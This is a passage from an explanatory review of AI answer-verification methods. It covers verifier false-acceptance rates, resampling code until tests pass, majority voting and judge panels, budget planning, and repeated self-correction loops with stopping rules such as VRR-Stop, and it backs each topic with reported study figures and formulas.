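1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about something visible that would distinguish them.
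2. **Measure.** In a new conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports.

The original answer stays accepted only if the model chooses it in the last step. Suppose the original answer is that an X-ray shows air around the lung, and the rival answer is that it shows fluid. Air looks dark on an X-ray and fluid looks white, so the question could be whether the abnormal area is dark or white. If the model reports that it is white, the original answer fails. The rival only helps to find a question that the original answer could fail, and doesn't count as a vote. Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge lacked such a question.

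| Model | False accept rate, ordinary check | False accept rate, MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 28% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 55% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 67% |

MirageCheck lowered the average false accept rate from 71% to about 45%. The best competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer it has to judge, had a rate 14.6 percentage points higher. But MirageCheck also rejects more correct answers, since its balanced accuracy of about 60% implies that the false reject rate rises from 19% to about 36%. With 41% of answers correct at the start, pass reliability (the share of accepted answers that are correct) improves from about 45% to 50%.

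MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, so Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among nine ordinary checks. On two of the collections, the majority vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%. The structure of the test therefore matters as well as the number of calls.

They also put both kinds of check into a five-turn loop. At each turn, the model received a verdict on its current answer with an explanation, and a request to look at the image again and provide a corrected answer. With the ordinary check, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the collection, ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

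With MirageCheck in the same loop, accuracy ended at 41.3% after five turns. The better feedback prevented the decline but produced no real improvement over the first answer. The share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at least once fell from 88% to 43%, although for MedGemma it rose on three of the five collections. All six models are small, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones, so these rates are weak evidence about larger models or other subjects.

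### Training on the errors that the verifier catches

In all of these loops, the model stays the same. A company can also use the verdicts as training data, and then a verifier's mistakes affect later answers too. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a common way to save money, in which a cheap model answers every question and a more expensive one checks the answers, replacing any it rejects with its own. These replacements seem ideal for training the cheap model because they cover exactly the questions it got wrong.

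But they cover only the errors the verifier caught. If the cheap model is wrong 40% of the time and the verifier's false accept rate is 30%, the verifier catches errors in 28% of all answers and misses them in 12%. Suppose training removes the errors the verifier catches and leaves the rest.

| Stage of training | Answers with an error the verifier catches | Answers with an error it misses | False accept rate |
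|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28% | 12% | 30% |
| Half of the caught errors removed | 14% | 12% | 46% |
| All of the caught errors removed | 0% | 12% | 100% |

The company pays for fewer and fewer replacements, and the verifier finds fewer and fewer faults. Users still receive wrong answers 12% of the time, even if every replacement is right. The verifier has not changed, but its false accept rate has risen to 100% because the only errors left are ones it cannot detect.

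Rajput and colleagues demonstrated this floor only in a simulation, where a small program learned to sort items into ten classes. The true error rate, which users would see, fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off, while the verifier's estimate of it stayed below 5%. With a perfect verifier, the true error rate fell to zero. The floor was lower than the 33% that the simple argument predicts because some of what the program learned from the errors it was shown carried over to errors it was not shown.

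The training did not work with real language models. Rajput and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the school maths problems it had got wrong, with GPT-4o mini as verifier and teacher. The model got worse, and the share of wrong answers reaching users rose from 14% to as much as 32%. The verifier's estimate of that share stayed at about 3% throughout, so anyone relying on it would have missed the increase. This was a single training run, but the gap between 3% and 32% is too large to be due to chance. Checking a small sample of answers independently of the verifier would have revealed the gap.

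Before any training, Rajput and colleagues also measured how the false accept rate depends on the answering model and the verifier. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 12% for answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 55% for answers from one 28 times larger, probably because a more capable model makes more convincing mistakes. On difficult maths problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4.1 cut the false accept rate from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, although only 39% were wrong, so the expensive model had to answer nearly half of the questions.

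## Code resampled until the tests pass: the limit set by false acceptance

A program is easier to check than a description of a medical image, because a computer can run it. A system can ask a language model for a program, run tests on it, and ask for another if any test fails, until one passes them all or the budget runs out. Tests written by people are unlikely to repeat the model's own misunderstandings, but tests an agent writes itself may repeat them. Both kinds of test try only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can still pass.

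*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed a large apparent gain from this loop. On a collection of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt solved 56%, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. However, the same tests were used to select and grade the successful attempts, so a wrong program that passed counted as a solution.

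### The chance of submitting a correct program

Let a be the chance that a new program is correct and the tests accept it, and s the chance that the tests accept it, right or wrong. The loop submits a correct program at the first attempt with probability a. To do so at the second, it must reject the first program, which has probability 1 − s, and then draw a correct one that passes. Over N attempts, the chances add up to

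a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1) a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is pass reliability, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the tests accept at least one of the N programs, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the same formula holds for a system that draws all N programs at once and submits one of the passing programs at random.

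Suppose 30% of the model's programs are correct, and the tests accept 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. Then a = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and s = 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the limit is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%.

| Attempts | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Submits nothing | Submits a correct program if no wrong one ever passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 59% | 27% |
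| 2 | 43% | 22% | 35% | 47% |
| 5 | 61% | 32% | 7% | 79% |
| 10 | 66% | 34% | under 1% | 96% |
| 100 | 66% | 34% | 0% | 100% |

False acceptance causes a loss of only 4 percentage points with two attempts but 30 with ten. Iyengar proves that the loss is never more than the number of attempts times the false accept rate, so if the tests accept one wrong program in a thousand, the loss over a hundred attempts is at most 10 points.

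*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a loop with no limit on attempts needs 1/s of them on average. That is 2.4 attempts in the example, compared with 3.7 if no wrong program ever passed, so false acceptance makes the loop look more efficient than it is. In their analysis, the gain over a single unchecked program depends on the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, the measure Wu and colleagues use. Here the difference is 0.7, so the gain is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7/0.41, or 36 percentage points.

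False rejections mostly use up attempts, unless the tests reject every correct program the model can write. In a collection of competition problems, Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the collection itself listed as correct. Some of these problems allow several outputs, but the tests accept only one.

The formula describes a single task with a fixed chance of success, so applying it to an average over many tasks can mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of problems from MATH, a collection of difficult maths problems, on an average attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time, as in the last column of the table. According to Iyengar, the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

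### Weak tests and weaker models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated the limit on real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few tests each. Other researchers had already extended both with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to check which accepted programs were correct. For most models, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

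One HumanEval exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program written by the model CodeGen-6B also rounded each number down to a whole number. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended tests.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This limits the accuracy a weak model can reach by resampling. If a strong model is right 85% of the time on the first attempt and only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. Several of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o by resampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

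The original HumanEval tests are unusually thin, and the models are now old, but a similar gap exists for a much stronger model on real software. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 issues from software projects in *SWE-Proof*. Its changes passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Language models then tried to write new tests that Claude's change would fail and the project's own fix would pass. Claude's changes passed the hidden tests and survived this audit for only 58.2% of the issues, so about 31.5% of the changes that passed the hidden tests failed the audit.

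Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing changes were wrong. The audit searched for inputs that would expose a difference, so we would expect it to find more wrong changes. It may also have counted some acceptable changes as wrong, because an issue may not specify how the software should behave in unusual cases.

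### Why later acceptances are worse

According to the formula, a program accepted at the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted at the first. Stroebl and colleagues found that, across a collection of tasks, programs accepted later were less likely to be correct. The model solves most easy tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mainly hard ones, where correct programs are rare and wrong ones get many chances to pass.

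They describe this with a simple model of two kinds of task, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama is right 87% of the time on these and 13% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The following table shows the results at each attempt.

| Attempt | Tasks that get this far | Pass reliability at this attempt |
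|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% |

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Let a correct program be worth 1, no program 0, and a wrong one −c. Another attempt is worthwhile only if a program accepted at that attempt is correct with probability above c/(1 + c). If c is 1, this threshold is 50% and the loop should stop after two attempts. If c is 2, it is 67% and one attempt is best. If c is 10, it is 91% and the model should not attempt the tasks at all.

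Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts directly from the generated programs, without this simplified model. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even with computing time treated as free. Across the different levels of harm, it was often below ten. Reliability fell more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so more attempts were worthwhile when the harm was set low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

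### Stronger models write more convincing mistakes

Iyengar reanalysed Stroebl and colleagues' HumanEval programs from 17 models and found what looks like the opposite pattern, with wrong programs from better models passing the tests more often. This false accept rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The trend was the same on MBPP across ten models. Rajput and colleagues' language-model verifier also accepted more wrong answers from larger models.

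The two papers measure different quantities, although Iyengar calls the result a replication. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass. The first can fall while the second rises. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 3% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, 21% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

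For verifiers that give a score instead of a verdict, Iyengar found a simpler explanation. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and found that reward models, which are trained to score answers, gave the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. When every answer above a fixed threshold was accepted, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each size so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. This correction isn't available for a pass/fail test, which has no threshold to adjust.

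A system can also skip the threshold and submit the answer with the highest score. Its accuracy is then limited by the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. On MATH-500, choosing by a score that combined many verifiers gave 86% to 93% correct answers, compared with about 81% for language models that judged each answer right or wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

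### Majority voting on MATH

Maths problems often come without tests for checking answers, so many systems draw a large number of answers and submit the most common one. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. At least one answer was correct for 98.44% of the problems, but neither majority voting nor a reward model picked a correct answer for much more than 41%. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 added less than one percentage point. In Iyengar's analysis of the same answers, majority voting levelled off near 43%.

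The accuracy of majority voting levels off because voting ignores rare answers. Suppose the correct answer to a problem appears 5% of the time and one wrong answer appears 20% of the time. Of 10,000 answers, about 500 are correct, but about 2,000 give the same wrong answer. Sampling more answers makes the vote more certain to choose that wrong answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that with enough answers, majority voting always returns the model's most likely one. A verifier that never accepted a wrong answer could select any one of the 500 correct answers.

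At least on easier problems, the rare correct answers usually come from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school maths problems and found it valid in more than 90% of cases, including most of those where the model was seldom right. A better verifier would therefore have soundly reasoned answers to select.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. On 38 of the 128 problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing their answers would have raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, but the gain was 1.6.

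### When more judges make acceptance less reliable

Another remedy is to ask several judges about each answer and accept it if most of them approve. Let T be the share of correct answers that the judges accept, F the share of wrong ones, and p the share of answers that are correct before the check. Pass reliability is then

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

For a given p, pass reliability depends only on the ratio F/T. Replacing one judge with a majority vote of several therefore lowers pass reliability exactly when it multiplies F by a larger factor than T.

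A majority vote can lower pass reliability because it amplifies the verdict that most judges would reach on their own. In an example from Iyengar, a judge accepts each of 60% of the wrong answers with probability 0.75, and each of the other 40% with probability 0.05. One judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A very large panel accepts nearly all of the first group and none of the second, or about 60% of wrong answers. Suppose every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, so that voting doesn't change how many of those pass. If 40% of all answers are correct, pass reliability, the share of accepted answers that are correct, falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

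The result is different if each correct answer has a 60% chance of convincing a judge, because a very large panel then accepts all correct answers. Pass reliability rises from 46% with one judge to 53% with the panel, although the panel also accepts more wrong answers.

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight language models. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Each vote came from a judge chosen at random. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of only 1.026. Nine votes lowered the limit on success for 61% of the problems, but the average limit hardly moved. Measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the money spent on extra votes was mostly wasted.

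Disagreement among the same judges was more useful on GPQA. Using nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. Success improved by 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. For k judges with average correlation φ, the effective number of independent votes is

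k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. However many similar judges join the panel, the number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. On a similar set of sentences, the panel did clearly worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%). More sophisticated weighting of the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose.

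### Choosing the budget from a labelled pilot

Nine votes are worthwhile on GPQA but not on MATH-500, and the number of judges alone is not enough to tell which case applies. Iyengar therefore proposes a method, SPLIT, that takes measurements before allocating the budget. It draws a few dozen answers to each task in a sample and records which are correct and which the verifier accepts. From these records it estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly errors are correlated. SPLIT then uses the success formula to predict the result of each way to divide the budget among models, attempts and checks, and chooses the best.

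On maths, science, programming and software-agent tasks outside the pilot, the chosen plan came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. "Always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget could not pay for even one answer from it. "Always take nine votes" lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, where the votes helped but the money could have been spent on more answers.

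In an experiment with a software agent, the right amount of checking depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt per issue, filtering the result through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct changes and the agent could not try again. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

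SPLIT's predictions were useful even when they were inaccurate. On MATH, its largest error in predicting a success rate averaged 11 points, but the plan it chose lost only about half a point. Most of the error affected all plans alike, so their ranking was nearly right. SPLIT did not clearly beat simple rules everywhere. On competition programming with real tests, it beat the strongest-model rule by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and under some prices the rule did half a point better.

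Labeling programs as correct or incorrect takes the most work. The pilot in the programming experiment needed labels for 6,720 programs, 32 from each of three models on each of 70 tasks. A fuller set of tests supplied these labels automatically. A company without such tests would need people to examine the programs, and their labels must be more accurate than the verifier being measured. Estimating pass reliability alone takes much less work. If reviewers examine 100 accepted programs from different tasks and find 66 correct, the estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points.

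SPLIT also assumes that submitting a wrong program is no worse than submitting nothing. Counting any harm from wrong programs can reduce the best number of attempts to a handful or to zero, as in Stroebl and colleagues' results. The pilot must also resemble the work that follows. When Iyengar used only the oldest software agents to predict how many issues a larger pool of agents would solve, small pilots gave predictions that were far too low. A company that switches to a stronger model needs a new pilot, because the new model's mistakes may pass the old tests more often.

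## Repeated verify-and-repair: when another round makes the result worse

Many agents keep revising one candidate instead of generating new ones. This preserves work that is mostly right, such as a long document with one wrong figure, but each round can also make the candidate worse.

### Where constant revision settles

Suppose every round revises every candidate, whether or not it needs it. If s is the share of correct candidates before a round, a the repair rate and b the damage rate, the share after the round is

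s′ = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so that (1 − s)a = sb. This happens at the fixed point

s* = a/(a + b).

With a repair rate of 0.5 and a damage rate of 0.3, the share of correct candidates approaches a fixed point of 62.5%. If it starts at 40%, it rises to 58% after one round and 61.6% after two. If it starts at 90%, it falls to 68% after one round and keeps falling toward the same 62.5%.

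Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − a − b, so after t rounds

s_t = s* − (1 − a − b)^t × (s* − s_0).

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this law for language models that reconsider their own answers. They estimated the two rates from a single round, used them to predict later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. They tested eight models and eight sets of questions, though not all 64 combinations. The predicted and measured curves are close, but they show this only in graphs and give no measure of the error.

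In a more convincing test, they set the initial accuracy of Llama 3 8B to six levels, from 0% to 100%, and it converged to the same final value each time. They also reproduced a failure in which the prompt asked "Are you sure?" and the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from round to round towards a fixed point below its starting level.

The same group had already measured both rates for eleven models in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The table shows some of their results, in percent, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The last column extrapolates from one round by applying the formula to their rates.

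| Model | First answers correct | Correct after one review | Repair rate | Damage rate | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 99 |

GPT-4 Turbo was over seven times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a correct one, but reviewing still lowered its accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to repair. It would have had to damage correct answers half as often just to break even. Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever damaged a correct answer, so its fixed point is high, but it repaired wrong answers so rarely that it would need about nine rounds to close half of the gap to that point.

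A prompt that raises the repair rate can also raise the damage rate. When the prompt urged Llama 3 8B to look for errors, the model's repair rate on these problems rose from 45% to 48%, but its damage rate rose from 8% to 22%. That lowers the fixed point from 84% to 68%, below the model's first-answer accuracy of 71%.

Better models don't necessarily have higher repair rates. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested whether three older models could correct their wrong answers to harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat, which was right 94% of the time, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which were right 66% and 70% of the time, repaired 27% and 29%. Li suggests that strong models are left with deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make many arithmetic slips. With only 30 errors from DeepSeek-Chat, the difference could be due to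 chance, and Li's explanation relies on the models' classification of the errors. But if the pattern is real, a stronger model needs a very low damage rate for repeated revision to be worthwhile.

### Adding a verifier that makes mistakes

Revising only the candidates that a verifier rejects can protect correct work. Suppose the verifier has a false accept rate of 0.4 and a false reject rate of 0.1. The repair and damage rates are still 0.5 and 0.3, and 40 of 100 candidates are correct at the start.

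The simplest rule is to stop at the first acceptance. Of 100 candidates, the first check accepts 36 correct ones and 24 wrong ones. The agent revises the other 40, which raises the number correct among them from 4 to about 21. The second check accepts about 19 correct candidates and 8 wrong ones, and later rounds proceed the same way. In the end 64.5% of the results are correct, barely more than with constant revision. About two thirds of the remaining errors were accepted at the first check and so were never revised.

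The agent could instead keep checking candidates that have already passed, and revise whenever the verifier rejects one. In a given round, a wrong candidate becomes correct if the verifier rejects it and the revision works, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A correct candidate becomes wrong if the verifier rejects it and the revision breaks it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. These are the effective repair and damage rates, so the fixed point is 0.3/0.33, or about 91%.

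This large gain depends on the verifier's errors being independent from one check to the next. If they are, a wrong candidate that passes one check has a 60% chance of failing the next. But if the verifier accepts an answer because it makes the same systematic error as the generator, it will probably accept the answer again. In the extreme case, where the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, an accepted candidate never changes, so rechecking gives the same result as stopping at the first acceptance, 64.5%.

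Even a few permanent false acceptances are enough to spoil the gain. Suppose the verifier will always accept one in ten newly made wrong candidates, and accepts each of the other nine with probability 1/3 at each check. Its false accept rate on new candidates is still 0.4. Sometimes the verifier rejects a correct candidate and the agent breaks it while trying to repair it, or a failed repair replaces one error with another. The verifier will always accept one in ten of these new errors, so permanent errors accumulate over repeated rounds.

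| Rule | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always revise | 58% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62.5% |
| Stop at first acceptance | 57% | 62% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64.5% |
| Recheck, fresh errors | 57% | 68% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 91% |
| Recheck, one in ten errors permanent | 57% | 67% | 73% | 78% | 80% | 0% |

The last row peaks at 80% after eight rounds and falls to about 50% after a hundred. This decline doesn't show in the verifier's pass rate, because the verifier always accepts the permanent errors. In Jin and colleagues' work on medical-image models, the second answer matched or fitted the model's original error in 79% of cases, which suggests that persistent errors are common when a model checks itself.

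### VRR-Stop: estimating whether another round will help

Wu and colleagues built a stopping rule, VRR-Stop, on the repair and damage rates. At each round, a verifier judges the current candidate eight times, and VRR-Stop uses the votes to update q, its estimated probability that the candidate is correct. By Bayes' theorem, each vote to accept multiplies the odds by

(1 − false reject rate)/(false accept rate),

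and each vote to reject multiplies them by

(false reject rate)/(1 − false accept rate).

With the error rates used above, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 2.25 and a rejection divides them by 6. VRR-Stop then calculates how much another revision would be expected to change the probability that the candidate is correct:

expected gain = (1 − q) × repair rate − q × damage rate.

The agent revises if the gain is positive and otherwise submits the candidate. This is the same as revising while q is below the fixed point, which is 62.5% here. The table starts from a probability of 40%.

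| Votes to accept, out of 8 | Probability q that the candidate is correct | Expected gain from revising | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.8% | −30 points | Submit |
| 7 | 97% | −28 points | Submit |
| 6 | 71% | −6 points | Submit |
| 5 | 15% | +38 points | Revise |

After a revision, VRR-Stop also adjusts q for the chance that the revision repaired or damaged the candidate. With five votes, this adjustment raises q from 15% to 53% before the next vote.

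VRR-Stop estimates the repair and damage rates from up to 300 labelled pairs of candidates, before and after a revision. It estimates the verifier's error rates without labels, by modelling the vote counts as coming from two groups, correct candidates and wrong ones. Large errors in these estimates can be harmless, because the decision depends only on whether the expected gain is above or below zero. For example, if the estimated gain is 5 points and the true gain is 38, the action is the same.

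In one test with Mistral-7B, the estimated false accept rate was 66 percentage points too low, yet VRR-Stop got 46.3% of answers correct, compared with 46.7% using the true rates. Both scores were below the 50.7% Mistral would have scored with no revision. Mistral's revisions repaired 1.4% of wrong answers and damaged 86% of correct ones, so revising was a bad idea at almost any value of q.

The calculation also treats the eight votes as independent. If they are all copies of one judgement, eight acceptances provide no more evidence than one and should raise q only from 40% to 60%. That is below the fixed point, so the agent should revise, but VRR-Stop would calculate q as 99.8% and submit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated votes may be correlated.

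### The 60.6-point gain and the test behind it

The main result comes from 500 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered and revised. Five fixed rounds of revision lowered the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. VRR-Stop averaged 0.72 rounds and ended at 72.2%, which is 60.6 percentage points higher than five fixed rounds but only 2.2 points higher than making no revisions. The 2.2-point gain could be due to chance.

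Five rounds did so much harm because Wu and colleagues had deliberately corrupted the revisions. They changed a number or condition in the copy of the problem that the model used for revising, while the verifier and the final grading used the original. One problem involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The model's first answer, $75, was correct but received only four of eight votes for acceptance. The copy used for revising had "every 17 minutes", so the model changed its answer to $40, which received six of eight votes.

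In this setting, the first revision damaged 79% of correct answers. An agent that loses track of its instructions could make similar mistakes, but few agents work from a false problem statement every time. The test therefore shows that VRR-Stop can recognise a very harmful repair process and mostly avoid it, but it is weak evidence of how much VRR-Stop would help in an ordinary loop.

The table compares the percentage of correct final answers on the altered problems with that of an ordinary run on 200 problems. VRR-Guard is a fallback for verifiers that barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

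| Setting | No revision | Five fixed rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problem | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B, altered problem | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, altered problem | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

In the ordinary run, the damage rate was only 2%, and always revising gave the best result. A cautious rule gives up some of the gain when revision is safe.

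VRR-Stop failed with Llama-3-8B as the verifier. Llama-3-8B accepted 36% of wrong answers and only 39% of correct ones, so its votes carried almost no information. The statistical method could not separate correct answers from wrong ones, and estimated the false reject rate at 8% when it was 61%. VRR-Stop therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of an error and revised correct answers, making nearly all of them wrong. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 examples to 8% with 300.

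VRR-Guard keeps the first answer unless a revised one gets at least five more votes out of eight, and it uses none of these estimates. With Llama-3-8B, this restored accuracy to 79.3%, about what the model scored with no revision. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by trying every value from zero to eight on the same seven settings they report, so VRR-Guard may perform worse elsewhere. They also used labelled examples to decide in advance which settings needed the fallback, and did not test an agent that switches to it while running.

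### Rates that change from round to round

The convergence law assumes constant repair and damage rates. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant over several rounds for Llama 3 8B, but in Wu and colleagues' ordinary run with Qwen2.5-3B, the repair rate fell from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth, probably because the first rounds fixed the easy errors. With the first-round rates, the law predicts 94% correct answers after five rounds, but the actual figure was 87.5%. On the altered problems, it predicts about 29%, but the actual figure was 11.6%.

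A rate can also change suddenly. In another of their experiments, a tight length limit cut off many first answers, and initial accuracy was only 45%. Two rounds of revision completed the cut-off answers and raised accuracy to 87%. From the third round, the revisions used altered problems, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth. VRR-Stop reached only 69% because it could not identify the second round as the best time to stop from the rates it had learned in the first.

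The verifier's error rates can also change between rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open models that wrote their reasoning one step at a time and then judged the result. If a model rejected its reasoning, it named the first wrong step and rewrote everything from there. Over successive rounds, the models rejected a larger share of the wrong answers still in the loop, but recognised a smaller share of the correct ones. The overall accuracy of their verdicts stayed between 70% and 87%, which hid the decline in recognising correct answers.

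Some of this may come from selection, because the loop keeps the questions on which the verifier is least reliable, rather than from a change in the verifier. Suppose a model rejects correct answers to half of the questions 2% of the time and correct answers to the other half 40% of the time, for an average of 21%. About 95% of the correct answers it rejects belong to the second half. If the revised answers to the rejected questions are still correct and just as hard for the model to recognise, the false reject rate in the next round is 38%.

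Even so, the loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke only 3.9% of the initially correct ones. If these rates held at every level of accuracy, the loop would raise the accuracy of a model whose first answers are right less than about 73% of the time and lower the accuracy of one that is right more often.

The success of a repair also depends on where it restarts. Samanta and colleagues used the consensus of three Claude models to locate the first error in an answer. When an outside check had already established that the answer was wrong, restarting from a point before that error succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarting after it. In Li's experiment, however, giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku their own guess about the error's location roughly halved their repair rates, possibly because many of the guesses were wrong.

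### Undoing a bad revision

Another way to limit damage is to keep old versions and return to one if a revision makes things worse. *CyberCorrect*, which describes self-correction in control-engineering terms, does this with an error score between 0 and 1. The score combines three signals: how much five fresh solutions to the problem disagree, the model's stated uncertainty about its weakest step, and whether each step follows from the one before.

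After each revision, the system compares the new score with the old one:

- If the score has risen by more than 0.1, it restores the previous version.
- If the answer has gone back to what it was two rounds earlier, it submits the version with the lowest score so far.
- If the score has changed by less than 0.05, it stops and submits the new version.

It also stops after at most three rounds. On 440 reasoning tasks, the system reached 79.8% accuracy with GPT-4, compared with 73.6% for the best competing method. Without the rollback it reached 77.1%, a difference of about 12 tasks. The paper also reports that the rollback reduced "overshoot", meaning revisions that make an answer worse, from 15.6% to 8.2% of tasks. But it counts an overshoot whenever the error score rises by more than 0.1, whether or not a correct answer became wrong.

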